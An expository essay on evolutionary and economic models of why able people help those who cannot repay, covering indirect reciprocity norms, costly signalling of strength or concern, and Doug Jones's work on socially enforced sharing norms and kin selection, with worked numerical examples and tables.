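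| Able share (w) | Able person, inclusive norm | Able person, exclusive norm | Weak person, inclusive norm | Weak person, exclusive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Able people always do better under the exclusive norm, by (1 − w)c. The difference is 0.1 when one person in ten is weak and 0.7 when seven in ten are, at which point the inclusive norm leaves the able with almost nothing. Across the population, the able gain w(1 − w)c from exclusion and the weak lose w(1 − w)b, which is four times as much in this example.

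As before, the able get this gain only if enough of them change the norm together. While everyone else follows the inclusive norm, an able person who refuses to help a weak one saves 1 but loses w × r × b, which is 3 if w = 0.9 and r = 0.83.

How many of the able must change their minds to overturn an inclusive norm depends on the able share, w. Suppose that a share p of the able stop condemning refusals to the weak, and that each able person acts on their own judgement of the refuser. Refusing a weak person then saves c and loses (1 − p) × w × r × b. Refusal starts to save more than it loses when p reaches two-thirds if w = 0.9, 40% if w = 0.5, and 14% if w = 0.35. The norm therefore becomes easier to overturn as w falls, well before w is too low to sustain it even with all the able condemning such refusals.

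At about w = 0.30, no change of opinion is needed, because refusing gives a higher payoff even if everyone still condemns it. In a very long game, where r is close to 1, the inclusive norm fails when wb = c, which is also where an able person's payoff under it reaches zero. The −0.2 in the table is therefore the payoff able people would get under a norm they would already have abandoned.

They can still earn the 0.6 under the exclusive norm, but this depends on how refusers regain good standing. Under the rules of groups I and III, people lose enough by refusing that the coalition holds together at w = 0.2. If a person could refuse an able recipient and then regain good standing by refusing a weak one, as in group II, the exclusive norm would also fail at about 0.30.

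### When helping the weak costs less

The weak may need something that the able can provide cheaply. Suppose that helping a weak person costs k, which is less than c, while helping an able person still costs c. An able person then earns

wb − wc − (1 − w)k

under the inclusive norm. The exclusive norm still gives w(b − c), so the difference shrinks to (1 − w)k. If k is 0.1, the inclusive norm yields 2.69, 0.83 and 0.52 for the three able shares in the table, compared with 2.7, 0.9 and 0.6 under the exclusive norm. The able would come out ahead under the inclusive norm even if they were only 4% of the population, provided that they all followed it.

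The difference never changes sign, however small k is. Able people still save a little by leaving the weak out, unless they also help the weak to display their own strength. A lower cost mainly reduces what the able would gain from organising a change of norm.

Help that takes little from the giver also creates a loophole. Because any act of help restores standing, an able person could refuse another able person, saving 1, and later restore their standing by helping a weak person at a loss of 0.1. Refusing an able person therefore still loses the refuser only w × r × b, and the threshold for help among the able stays at about 0.30. Below it, the able stop helping each other. Good standing then brings them nothing, so they have no reason to give up even 0.1 to keep it, and they stop helping the weak as well.

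Observers could close the loophole by requiring anyone who refused an able recipient to make up for it by helping an able one. If they don't expect that person to help the weak in the meantime, the inclusive norm holds until w falls to about 10%. So helping the weak can remain worthwhile when able people are scarce, but only if it doesn't restore the good standing of someone who refused an able recipient.

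### Changing fortunes, mistakes and the spread of norms

The comparison between the norms took each person's ability as permanent. If it can change, able people also have the insurance motive behind the sick clubs. Suppose that everyone faces the same probabilities u and v, that helping anyone costs c, and that an able person expects N more turns after the present one. Counting those future turns, the able person does better under the inclusive norm if

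v × N > c/(b − c).

With b = 4, c = 1 and five more turns, v must exceed about 7%. Even people who are now able gain from including the weak if unable people recover with probability 14% per turn, but they gain from excluding the weak if that probability is 5%. When recovery is slow, the able have to support many weak people now, and much of the help they would get in return comes late, perhaps after their last turn.

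The condition does not depend on u, the risk of becoming weak. A higher risk makes an able person more likely to need support, but it also increases the number of weak people to support, and the two effects cancel. This holds only if everyone runs the same risk.

Mistakes about who is able can also cancel the advantage of exclusion. Suppose observers wrongly treat a share e of able people as weak, but never the reverse. The exclusive norm then gives an able person (1 − e)w(b − c) on average. With w = 0.9, b = 4 and c = 1, an error rate of 4% makes the inclusive norm better for the able, because excluding the weak gains them so little. With w = 0.3, the error rate would have to exceed three-quarters. Including the weak is therefore easiest to justify to the able when weak people are few and hard to identify.

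Mistakes do more damage when people form their opinions privately. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, found many evolutionarily stable rules under private assessment when nobody made errors, but none once they added errors. Both the inclusive and the exclusive norm assume that people agree on who deserves help, so the thresholds above may be too optimistic for either. Under the exclusive norm, observers must also agree on who is weak. Otherwise, a donor who refuses someone for being weak may lose standing with observers who think that person is able.

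The comparison also doesn't show how a population would move from one norm to another. If the able decide together, they have a reason to choose exclusion, but competition between groups could favour inclusion. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let norms evolve through multilevel selection, which acts on groups as well as individuals, and Stern Judging won. They did not compare inclusive and exclusive norms, but average payoffs suggest how the two might fare. An inclusive group earns w(b − c) per person, because every able donor helps. An exclusive group earns only w²(b − c), because able donors help only able recipients. With w = 0.3, b = 4 and c = 1, the averages are 0.9 and 0.27. Inclusion therefore has a large advantage if groups with higher average payoffs spread their norms, but exclusion has the advantage if a group's success depends only on how well its able members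 do.

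## Helping those who cannot repay as a signal of strength

Within the coalition of the able, a strong person loses nothing by refusing to help a weak one. But someone who gives food away and expects nothing back probably has plenty of it, which is useful to know for people choosing a hunting partner, a spouse or an ally. If seeing the gift makes them prefer the giver, the giver benefits from helping the weak even though nobody condemns refusals.

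Biologists and economists call this costly signalling. Anyone can boast of being strong, so boasts are poor evidence of strength. An act is good evidence if the strong gain by performing it and the weak would lose. Let c1 and c0 again be the costs to a strong and a weak person, and let σ be the benefit of making a good impression. Only the strong perform the act if

c1 < σ < c0.

This is the coalition's condition with σ in place of the value of good standing. The recipient's ability to repay appears nowhere in it.

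### How reciprocity could produce the signal

Observers need some reason to start treating help as evidence of the helper's quality. Lotem, Fishman and Stone proposed one in *From reciprocity to unconditional altruism through signaling benefits* (2003), whose model Lotem summarises in *Publications with abstracts*. The model begins with direct reciprocity among individuals in a high-quality or a low-quality state. In 2001 the same three researchers had found that such a population can be stable when those able to reciprocate play tit for tat and those unable to do so defect. Bystanders can then tell a good deal about people's quality from whether they help, even though nobody is helping to impress them.

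Bystanders can use this information in dealings that have nothing to do with the original game, such as choosing a mate. Each act of help then earns the helper a benefit σ, in addition to anything the recipient returns. Once σ exceeds c1, high-quality individuals gain immediately from every act of help, so they help unconditionally instead of copying their partner's last move. Low-quality individuals, for whom σ is less than c0, defect or play tit for tat. Lotem and his colleagues found that this combination is evolutionarily stable.

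If c1 is 1, c0 is 2.5 and σ is 1.5, a strong person gains 0.5 by helping someone who will never repay them, while a weak person would lose 1 by doing the same. *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2007) describes this result, in which people who can help at little loss to themselves benefit from helping those who cannot reciprocate, because this attracts partners who can.

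Helping someone who cannot repay can be better evidence of strength than helping someone who can. Suppose the recipient will later return a favour worth 2. A weak person who helps now loses only 0.5 on balance, which is less than σ, so the weak help too and observers can't tell them from the strong. If the recipient has nothing to return, only the strong help, so observers can tell the two apart.

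### When the signal is honest

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, derive the size of σ from the choices that observers make. They model a group of n people, with n between 10 and 100, about the size of a foraging band. Each member can provide a benefit g to every other member, at cost c1 if strong and c0 if weak. The game lasts one round, so reciprocity can't reward anyone for providing the benefit.

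Each member also chooses an ally. A strong ally is worth h to the chooser and a weak one only l, but nobody can see directly who is strong. The person who gets chosen gains a, and can be the ally of several people at once. If the strong provide the benefit and the weak don't, all n choosers pick from the wn people who did. Each provider therefore attracts 1/w choosers on average, and the signal is honest if

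c1 < a/w < c0.

Watching who helps must also be worth the small effort it takes choosers. It improves their choice only when a random pick would have been weak, so in a reasonably large group the effort must be less than (1 − w)(h − l).

With a = 0.5, c1 = 1 and c0 = 2.5, the signal is honest when the able share is between 20% and 50%. The table shows why. The last column gives w × r × b, the future help that an able person in the coalition would lose by refusing to help another able person, with b = 4 and r = 0.83 as before.

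| Able share (w) | Choosers per helper | Reward for the signal (a/w) | Strong helper's net gain | Weak imitator's net gain | Help at stake in the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −1.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.3 |

When few people are able to help, an able person has less reason to help in the coalition, because few others can help in return, but more reason to help as a signal, because more choosers compete for each strong ally. When only 10% of people are able, the reward for signalling is so large that the weak would imitate the strong, even at a cost of 2.5. If the weak cannot provide the benefit at all, the signal stays honest however few able people there are.

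This depends on who does the choosing. Gintis and colleagues assume that every chooser, strong or weak, is worth a to the person chosen. But a strong person may get nothing out of a weak ally. If only strong choosers count, there are wn of them for wn helpers, so the reward is a regardless of what share of people are strong. Helping is then worthwhile only if a exceeds c1, which it doesn't in the table. In this version, growing inequality neither increases nor removes the reward.

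The weak benefit from the help but lose as potential allies, because almost nobody chooses them under the honest signal, whereas under random choice each of them would gain a on average. In a group of 50 with an able share of 40%, a weak person receives 20g from the strong and gives up 0.5, so even a small g makes up for the loss. With an able share of 25%, each strong person has more reason to help, but there are fewer of them, so the same weak person receives only 12.5g.

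Gintis and colleagues also find that, besides honest signalling, an outcome in which nobody signals is stable whenever helping has a net cost for the strong (c1 is positive). If nobody treats help as evidence of strength, the strong gain nothing by helping, and if nobody helps, there is nothing to watch for. Chance or help among relatives could move a population out of this state. If the strong profit from the act itself, so that c1 is negative, only the signalling outcome is stable.

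The signal may also undermine itself over generations. The strong do better by a/w − c1, so if strength is inherited, their share of the population grows, and in the example helping stops being worthwhile once that share reaches 50%. The signal persists if enough children differ from their parents. In the researchers' equation, the strong share settles at 40% if 30% of strong parents' children are weak and 10% of weak parents' children are strong.

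### Prestige and the choice of partners

The idea that helping others shows strength goes back to the biologist Amotz Zahavi. His handicap principle holds that a burdensome trait, such as a peacock's train, is reliable evidence of quality because only the best individuals can bear it. He also applied the principle to helping, arguing that Arabian babblers, a species of bird, compete to perform acts such as mobbing predators because these acts win them social prestige.

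In 1998, Gilbert Roberts described the reward more specifically, under the name competitive altruism. People first help where others can see them, and then choose partners for a longer relationship. The most generous people tend to end up with each other or win the best mates. Because the reward depends on how much a person gives relative to rivals, giving can escalate, whereas in the donation game a donor either helps or doesn't.

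*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have often confused partner choice with indirect reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, a third party gives something up to reward a helper for what they did in the past. In partner choice, the third party expects to gain by picking the person likely to be the most valuable partner in future. Indirect reciprocity also requires people to refuse help to those who don't help others, so Roberts and colleagues think it cannot explain donations to charity, where the recipients' own record of giving plays no part.

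This matters for people with nothing to give, who lost help under the leading eight norms because their own refusals put them in bad standing. A donor who helps as a signal has no reason to check the recipient's standing, and an observer who wants a strong partner has no reason to hold the help against the donor, so nobody needs to excuse the weak or detect people who only pretend to be weak. The strong also have less to gain from agreeing to exclude the weak, because each would lose a way of attracting partners.

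Experiments support parts of this account. In several that Roberts and colleagues review, people contributed more to a group when their contributions were public, and more still when others would later choose partners. Those who contributed more got more profitable partnerships. Evidence that people choose the most cooperative allies outside the laboratory is mixed. Some people also hide their good deeds, perhaps because conspicuous generosity looks calculated.

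An audience can also increase help to recipients people would otherwise neglect. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants helped bots much less often than they helped people, but the gap narrowed when an observer could reward the participants. But the reward was help from the observer, so the result fits indirect reciprocity at least as well as signalling.

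### Help that costs almost nothing

As the strong get richer, any given act of help costs them less, but this alone doesn't stop it from signalling strength. Roberts and colleagues prefer the term "honest signalling" to "costly signalling" because cost alone doesn't make a signal honest, and c1 can be zero in the model of Gintis and colleagues. A strong swimmer who pulls a child out of a river may risk very little, but bystanders still learn something about the swimmer's strength because most people could not have done it.

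Helping does not signal strength if it is easy for everyone. With a = 0.5 and an able share of 40%, the reward is 1.25. If helping lowers the payoff of the strong by 0.1 and that of the weak by 2.5, only the strong help. If it lowers them by 0.1 and 0.3, everyone helps, and observers might as well choose allies at random. Observers then have no reason to reward help, and without a reward even the strong do better by not helping.

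Much of what weak people need, such as a meal or a small loan, is cheap for anyone who isn't destitute. Giving it therefore shows only that the giver isn't destitute, which observers usually know already. Someone who wants to stand out among the able has to give more than other able people can. This is a reason to prefer lavish gifts to small, useful ones, and a rich donor might signal more strength by building one splendid hospital than by paying for a thousand meals.

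Helping also works as a signal only when strength is hard to see. Gintis and colleagues define quality as something that affects what others gain from dealing with a person but that they can't easily assess directly. Extreme inequality is often obvious, and a person whose wealth everyone can see gains little by proving it, even if proving it is easy. The signal is therefore most useful to strong people whose strength is in doubt, such as newcomers or people with close rivals.

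### Why the strong would help and not show off

The benefit g doesn't appear in the condition for an honest signal. It could be zero or negative, and the strong would still gain from the act as long as observers took it as evidence of strength. People can show wealth by consuming it conspicuously or even destroying it, as the Kwakiutl did in some competitive potlatches, and they can show strength by bullying. Some Meriam men in the Torres Strait hunt fish with spears, which takes great skill and yields little food. In the model of rigid moral rules by Lie-Panis and colleagues, a contribution also secures trust because of what the contributor gives up, and it would do so even if it benefited nobody.

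Gintis and colleagues give three reasons why helpful signals might win out over wasteful ones. First, someone who provides a large public benefit may also be a more valuable ally, because skill at feeding the group is useful for feeding a spouse, and a person who shares generously in public may do so in private. Second, people may prefer, all else being equal, to ally with whoever has benefited them most. Third, food attracts a crowd, so more people see the signal.

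These reasons work well when the benefit goes to the whole group, as in their model, and less well when it goes only to the weak. An able chooser who has received nothing owes the giver no gratitude. Only the weak would favour the giver out of gratitude, and they may not be the allies the giver wants. The argument about audience size is stronger, since many people will talk about a donor who feeds many poor people, but a public bonfire would also draw a crowd. The first reason depends on whether kindness to the weak predicts kindness to an ally, which has more to do with the giver's intentions than with strength.

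Lotem and his co-authors describe a path that adds a historical reason for signalling strength by helping rather than through other displays. If observers first learned to read strength from help because reciprocity had already linked the two, help was established as a signal before other displays were. Roberts and colleagues suggest a similar solution. This early start explains why people once signalled by helping, but it wouldn't stop them from switching if another display later became easier to produce or see.

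### Help as a signal of concern

Observers may care more about whether they can trust a person than about whether that person is strong. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models help as evidence of how much the helper values the recipient. The helper's concern for the recipient, V, ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the helper's interests coincide with the recipient's, at 0 the helper is indifferent, and below 0 the helper gains from the recipient's losses.

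The helper first decides whether to give up c so that the recipient gains b. The recipient then decides whether to trust the helper. If the recipient doesn't, neither gets anything more. If the recipient does and the helper honors the trust, both get 1. In a version with illustrative numbers, a helper who betrays the trust gets 1.5 and the recipient loses 1. A helper who weights the recipient's payoff by V then values honoring the trust at 1 + V and betraying it at 1.5 − V, so only people with V above 0.25 honor it.

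Now suppose a gift costs 1.75 and is worth 2 to the recipient. A helper who intends to repay trust gains 1 + 3V from giving it and being trusted, which exceeds 1.75 exactly when V is above 0.25. A helper who intends to betray that trust gains 1.5 + V, which is less than 1.75 when V is below 0.25. The gift therefore separates the trustworthy from the untrustworthy perfectly. If giving did not win trust, only people with V above 0.875 would give.

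A useless gift that requires the same sacrifice is a much worse signal. Only people with V above 0.75 would give it in good faith. People with V below −0.25 would give it too, since they would enjoy the later betrayal and the gift wouldn't benefit someone they dislike. Barclay and colleagues stress that a useless gift can still work as a signal under some conditions. But in this example a useful gift is far better, because the benefit to the recipient makes it easier for people who care to give and harder for hostile people. This addresses the problem of wasteful displays better than a model of strength alone can.

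The recipient's trust must be worth something to the helper, so the recipient must be useful in some way. Barclay and colleagues describe Martu women in Australia's Western Desert, who hunt small animals and share the meat so evenly that the best hunters often keep only a small part of their catch. A woman who hunts badly can still look after a friend's children or collect firewood. She also helps by staying, since a larger group is safer from raids. The Martu judge generosity by the proportion a hunter gives away as well as the amount.

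The rich find that standard harder to meet. A gift that takes a tenth of a poor person's income may take a ten-thousandth of a rich person's, so the rich person's gift is much weaker evidence of concern. In the numerical example, if the gift costs only 0.1, even an indifferent person gives it, because they gain 1.5 by winning trust and then betraying it. Help that costs the giver so little is informative mainly when nobody else is looking and there is no trust to win. A person who then refuses to spend 0.1 to give someone 2 must value that person at less than 0.05. So as the cost of helping falls, observers learn less from help and more from a refusal, provided they find out about the refusal.

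Concern is also specific to a relationship. A strong person who cares about a weak neighbour may not care about an able stranger who hears of the help. Gintis and colleagues think a generous disposition will probably carry over to other relationships. If it doesn't, only the people who receive help will come to trust the helper, so the strong have a reason to help only those weak people whose trust they need.

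Helping can even attract partners whom the helper later exploits. Johnstone and Bshary modelled cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish but would rather eat the clients' mucus and skin. Many clients can't retaliate, so they can only watch how a cleaner treats others and decide whether to approach. In the model, cleaners help when they have little to gain from biting, which attracts clients later, when biting may gain them much more.

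For example, suppose biting is worth 1 to a hungry cleaner and 0.1 to a sated one, a cleaner loses 0.05 by helping, cleaners change state with probability 0.4 each round, and the next client sees a bite 75% of the time. The cleaner's best strategy is then to help when sated and bite when hungry. Clients do best to approach cleaners they haven't seen biting, as long as they lose between 0.67 and 1.15 times as much from a bite as they gain from a cleaning. A client that sees a cleaner help can usefully infer that it was probably not hungry a moment ago, but can't tell from this whether the cleaner cares.

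## Norms that set what the strong owe the weak

People who help to display their strength can choose whom to help and how much to give, but in many small societies custom determines both. Anthropologists have long reported that relatives owe each other food, shelter and support even when the recipient can't repay, and that other people care whether they meet these obligations. Such giving is usually called generalised reciprocity, in contrast to balanced reciprocity, where people expect something of about equal value in return.

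In *Socially Enforced Nepotism* (2016), the anthropologist Doug Jones examines which of these customs self-interested people could sustain if their abilities ranged from high to zero. In his model, people share a distributional norm, a rule for how much a person of one ability should receive from a person of another. He finds that many different norms are stable and that the weak fare far better under some than under others.

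### What a gift costs the strong and the weak

Jones lets donors choose how much to give, not only whether to help, with

benefit = ability^(1−t) × cost^t,

where t is between 0 and 1. Because t is below 1, each further unit of cost adds less benefit than the one before. A more able person produces more at the same cost, and a person with zero ability produces nothing at any cost.

If t = 0.5, the benefit is the square root of ability × cost, so giving b costs b²/ability. If a strong person has ability 4 and a weak person has ability 0.25, giving a benefit of 0.125 costs the weak person 0.0625 and the strong person about 0.0039, a sixteenth as much. At a cost of 0.0625, the strong person could give the weak one a benefit of 0.5.

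If both had to give exactly what they received, the weak person would choose to exchange a benefit of 0.125 each way. Her net gain is b − b²/0.25, which is largest when b is half her ability. The strong person would prefer to exchange 2 each way, but the weak one would have to spend 16 to match that. Exact balance therefore limits the pair to what suits the weaker one. The strong person could give her another 0.375 by spending less than 0.06 more, but he doesn't, because she would lose more by returning it than she gained from it.

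### Reputation as an estimate of ability

People in this model can't see each other's ability. Each person's reputation is a number, the ability that others ascribe to them. Donors use their own true ability and the recipient's reputation to find the amount the norm prescribes. Observers then use the same norm in reverse, working out how able a donor would have to be for it to prescribe the gifts they gave, given the recipients' reputations.

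Suppose the norm sets each gift at one tenth of the donor's ability multiplied by the recipient's ability. Someone who gives 0.4 to a recipient with a reputation of 2 earns a reputation of 2. If the recipient's reputation were only 1, the same gift would earn the donor a reputation of 4, because only a donor with an ability of 4 would owe that much to such a weak recipient.

Reputations therefore depend on other reputations, as in Google's ranking of web pages, where a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. Jones tested whether such a circular calculation settles down. In a simulated group of 40, everyone started with random private opinions of everyone else's ability. In each round, each player helped five others. Every other player saw three of those five gifts, made a new estimate of the giver's ability and averaged it with the old one. The estimates converged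 on the players' true abilities. The players disagreed at the start but saw gifts accurately, so this was a milder test than one with the constant errors that undo agreement under some of the leading eight norms.

Exactly balanced exchange fails even the milder test. The estimates don't converge, and many become wildly exaggerated. Jones compares the problem to two tit-for-tat players, who can't reach cooperation unless they start with it. His remedy, which he calls Almost Balanced Reciprocity, is to let the weaker person receive slightly more than she gives.

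### What keeps a norm in place

A norm can be stable in Jones's model only if everyone who takes part receives more than they give up in the long run. Anyone who didn't would do better to stop helping.

People must also gain nothing by posing as weaker or stronger than they are. A strong person can pose as weak by giving only what a weak person would, but this lowers their reputation, so others help them less. Posing as stronger brings more help but requires giving more. Rewards must therefore rise with ability fast enough to stop the strong from hiding their strength, but not so fast that the weak overextend themselves to look strong.

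Finally, inconsistent giving must carry a penalty. Otherwise, a strong person could give lavishly to other strong people, give nothing to the weak and still seem fairly able on average. Jones's observers therefore give more weight to a gift that falls short of the norm than to one that exceeds it.

Suppose t = 0.5, so that the cost of a gift is proportional to its square, and the norm prescribes equal gifts to two recipients. A donor gives one recipient a gift that costs her 3 units and the other a gift that costs 1. If observers weighed shortfalls and excesses equally, she would earn the same reputation as someone who gave two gifts costing 2 units each, for the same total cost. The parameter ω sets the extra weight on shortfalls. With ω at 0.5, she earns only the reputation of someone whose gifts cost 1.4 units each, so she could have earned it at a total cost of 2.8 units instead of 4.

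This penalty protects the weak. A strong person who neglects them looks weaker to everyone who sees it, including other strong people, and so receives less from them. The norm therefore includes the weak, although the strong would still gain if they all agreed to leave them out.

### How much the strong can be made to give

Pure altruism would produce the largest total benefit. Everyone would give until one more unit of cost produced only one more unit of benefit. With t = 0.5, each person would give half of their ability to each recipient, which is 2 for a strong person and 0.125 for a weak one. But a strong person who posed as weak would receive as much as before and avoid nearly all of the cost. Jones concludes that self-interested people could not enforce this norm.

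A calculation for a simple group shows how far short of pure altruism a stable norm must stop. Half of its members have ability 4 and half have ability 0.25, and everyone deals equally often with both kinds. Strong people give each other 2, at a cost of 1. Weak people give everyone 0.125. Let h be what a strong person gives a weak one, and add up each person's dealings with one strong partner and one weak partner. An honest strong person receives 2.125 and spends 1 + h²/4, so earns

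1.125 − h²/4.

A strong person who poses as weak receives h + 0.125 and spends almost nothing, and so earns about h + 0.117. A weak person earns exactly h, because the 0.125 from the weak partner covers the cost of the two gifts.

| What the strong give the weak (h) | Honest strong person | Strong person posing as weak | Weak person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (exact balance) | 1.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
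| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2 (pure altruism) | 0.13 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

Raising h from 0.125 to 0.5 costs a strong person about 0.06 and gives a weak one 0.375. The norm holds until h reaches about 0.83, when posing as weak starts to earn more than honesty. (If people of intermediate ability were present, the strong could also pose as slightly weaker, and the norm would have to deter that too.)

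The flexible norm of Lie-Panis and colleagues collapses once excuses become too easy to fake. Jones's model works without anyone having to detect fakers. Anyone can pass as weak, but the strong do better by being honest because the weak receive less. This deterrent requires that the weak always end up worse off than the strong. A strong person who posed as weak would receive what the weak receive while giving up less, and so would already be better off than the weak. Honesty must leave the strong even better off than that, or they would pose.

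The limit on h falls with the share of strong people, w, from 0.98 when 90% of the group is strong to 0.71 when 30% is and 0.49 when 10% is. As strong people become very rare, the limit falls to 0.125, the amount under exact balance. Among equally generous donors in the donation game, help collapsed once w fell below a threshold. Here help shrinks gradually, partly because donors can reduce their gifts and a strong person loses almost nothing by giving the first small amount.

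By contrast, when the gap in ability widens because the strong become stronger, the weak can share in that strength under a generous norm. If the strong had ability 40 instead of 4, a weak person would still receive 0.125 under exact balance, because her own ability sets that amount. But with half the group strong, the limit on h would rise tenfold, to 8.3. Strong people would be giving each other 20, so they would have much more to lose from a reputation for weakness. They would also give up less for each unit of help to the weak.

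Jones considers the norm that produces the largest total net benefit without giving anyone a reason to pose. Under this norm, the strong give substantial help even to people who can give nothing, and other strong people reward them for it. Under Almost Balanced Reciprocity, people who can give nothing receive almost nothing. Both norms are stable once everyone follows them, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one a group follows.

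### Crediting the sacrifice as well as the gift

A norm can be more generous still if observers know something about how much a giver sacrificed. Jones cites the passage in Mark's Gospel in which a poor widow's two small coins count for more than the larger gifts of the rich. Generalised Reciprocity, the norm in his simulations, gives some credit for this kind of sacrifice.

Such credit helps by making it harder to pose as weak. In the example, a weak person spends 0.0625 on each gift, while a strong person posing as weak spends 0.0039. If observers could require anyone claiming to be weak to spend as much as the weak do, the pretender would earn h instead of h + 0.117, and the limit on h would rise from 0.83 to 0.92. If observers knew the exact benefit and cost of every gift, they could calculate the giver's ability, and posing would be impossible. Even pure altruism would then be stable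 in this group, because an honest strong person would still earn a little and would earn less if everyone stopped helping her.

However, benefits are usually easier to observe than sacrifices, and many groups seem to avoid judging effort at all. Lie-Panis and colleagues note that in many subsistence societies hunters divide a kill by fixed roles, such as the spotter, the first to strike and the owner of the harpoon, regardless of who contributed most that day. Rules like these leave little room for argument, but a weak hunter who tried hard gets no extra credit.

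### Which norm spreads

Jones next considers groups in which some members follow Almost Balanced Reciprocity ("balanced" players) and others follow Generalised Reciprocity ("generous" players). Each person has two reputations, one among the followers of each norm. People accurately judge those who share their norm and misjudge the rest. In a group of 40 split equally between the norms, a balanced player with an ability of 1.925 has a reputation of only 1.156 among generous players, because she gives less than they think a strong person should. A generous player with an ability of 1.725 has a reputation of 1.958 among balanced players, because he gives more than they expect.

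Observers approve of giving that follows their own norm, so whichever type is more common in a group usually earns more. Both types usually do better in groups with more generous players. But if neither type compromises, being common within a group is a bigger advantage than belonging to a generous group. The norm that starts out more common in the population then takes over completely, even if it leaves the average person worse off than the other norm would.

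Relatedness by itself changes this only a little. Jones uses an average relatedness of 0.06 within groups, about half that of first cousins. If 90% of the population follows the balanced norm and groups have 40 members, a generous player has about six generous companions on average, compared with about four if people were grouped at random. Two extra generous companions are not enough to make up for being in the minority.

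The outcome can change when people compromise. In one version, all members of a group settle on the intermediate norm that best fits their combined behaviour. Both types then earn more than they would by insisting on their own norm. Strong players influence the compromise more than weak ones do. If most of the strong are balanced players, the norm shifts towards larger rewards for the strong, whereas if most are generous, it shifts towards larger rewards for the average member.

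For a given mix of players, the balanced type still does slightly better than the generous type in these groups. But generous players are more likely than others to have generous relatives in their group, and those who are strong help shift the compromise. With relatedness at 0.06, this is enough for a rare generous type to earn more on average than a common balanced type.

In another version, the balanced and generous types refuse to change, and a third type adopts whatever compromise fits its group. This third type generally does better than both and becomes common. Being in the minority is then less of a disadvantage, since most people adapt to their group. A few generous relatives can outnumber the balanced players in their group and draw the adaptable majority towards generosity. The population eventually shifts from a mix of balanced and adaptable players to a mix of generous and adaptable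 players, and doesn't shift back.

These results come from simulations in which payoffs directly determine numbers of offspring and groups reliably find a stable compromise. They show that a generous norm can spread even when it starts out rare, which the simpler model of two stubborn types ruled out. They don't establish how often real groups have shifted to such a norm.

### What kinship contributes

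Generalised Reciprocity depends on kinship to become common, but not to remain stable. Once everyone follows the norm, even a purely selfish person among strangers has reason to follow it. Without relatedness, however, generous players would be no more likely than others to have generous companions, and the balanced type would spread because of its slight advantage within compromising groups. Jones told Siegel, a science writer at the University of Utah, that the theory "doesn't work with just a random group of individuals".

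Standard kin selection theory predicts little help at such low relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if relatedness × b > c. At a relatedness of 0.06, the benefit would have to be nearly 17 times the cost. But the help also benefits the recipient's other relatives, who share some of the recipient's genes. Each helper therefore gains from the others' help, and a group can do better by enforcing help than by leaving the choice to each person.

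Jones (2017), in *Kin selection and ethnic group selection*, gives a formula for this effect. If n people with relatedness ρ to each other and to the recipient act together, they behave as if their relatedness to the recipient were

nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 20 helpers with ρ = 0.06, this effective relatedness is 0.56, higher than that of full siblings acting alone. The benefit then need only be 1.8 times the cost. A ρ of 0.06 is realistic for small societies. Jones reports a median of 0.058 for ten tribal populations, and *Extraordinary siblings* (Jones, 2025) cites a median of 0.079 for 24 groups of Amazonian farmers.

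The later paper also shows that inequality among the helpers weakens their agreement. Jones imagines three brothers, one of whom often needs help and can never repay it. The other two agree to match each other's help in proportion to their abilities. If the stronger has ability A and the weaker has ability a, they treat the third as if their relatedness to him were

½(A + a) / (A + ½a).

This is 0.67 when they are equally able and falls to the ordinary 0.5 when the weaker brother can't help at all. With abilities of 4 and 0.25, it is 0.52. The stronger brother bears nearly the whole cost, and the other's promise to match him adds little. So a strong helper has more reason to join such an agreement when others of similar strength also join.

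Promises can also fail if the brothers help only once, because the stronger can do nothing after the weaker has kept his promise. Effective relatedness then drops back to 0.5. If they help repeatedly, the weaker brother can retaliate. With equal abilities and a 50% chance of another round each time, effective relatedness recovers to 0.6.

### Small groups and visible gifts

The argument from kinship doesn't extend to nations, even though their members share distant ancestors. Hamilton's rule assumes that selection barely changes how common a gene for helping is over the generations separating a shared ancestor from the descendants who help each other. Jones illustrates the problem with a woman deciding whether to rescue her brother. If some of her other siblings have already died rescuing one another, their deaths have removed copies of the gene from the family, so her surviving brother is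 less likely to carry it than their relatedness suggests. This matters little in a small kin group over a few generations, but in large groups that last for centuries, even weak selection adds up, and relatedness no longer predicts who shares the gene. Jones thinks any process like kin selection in large groups would have to work through competition between cultures.

Reputation is also harder to maintain in large groups, because observers need to know how much a donor gave, who received it and how able others think the recipient is. Jones contrasts this with money, which allows millions of strangers to trade because each payment settles the debt at once. Money has no built-in way to reward someone for helping a person who can't pay. A community that tracks reputations can give extra credit for such help, but this works best among people who meet face to face and know one another's reputations.

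Economists have studied similar norms among unrelated people and found a harsher result for the poor. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models a group whose members decide what share of their income to put into a common pool, which the group then divides equally. Everyone sees all past contributions. A norm sets how much people at each income should pay, and if anyone pays less, the others can punish them by no longer contributing. If the same people are always rich, no such norm lasts, however patient they are.

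Suppose one of two members has an income of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and both are supposed to contribute everything. Each ends up with 0.5, so the rich one loses 0.3 every time. As in the sick clubs, he has a reason to contribute only if he may need help himself later. If each person values income by its square root and the two are equally likely to hold either position in the next period, the rich one contributes as long as he values the next period at least 0.87 times as much as the present one. If they swap positions only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.965. If they never swap, he has no reason to contribute, however much he values the future.

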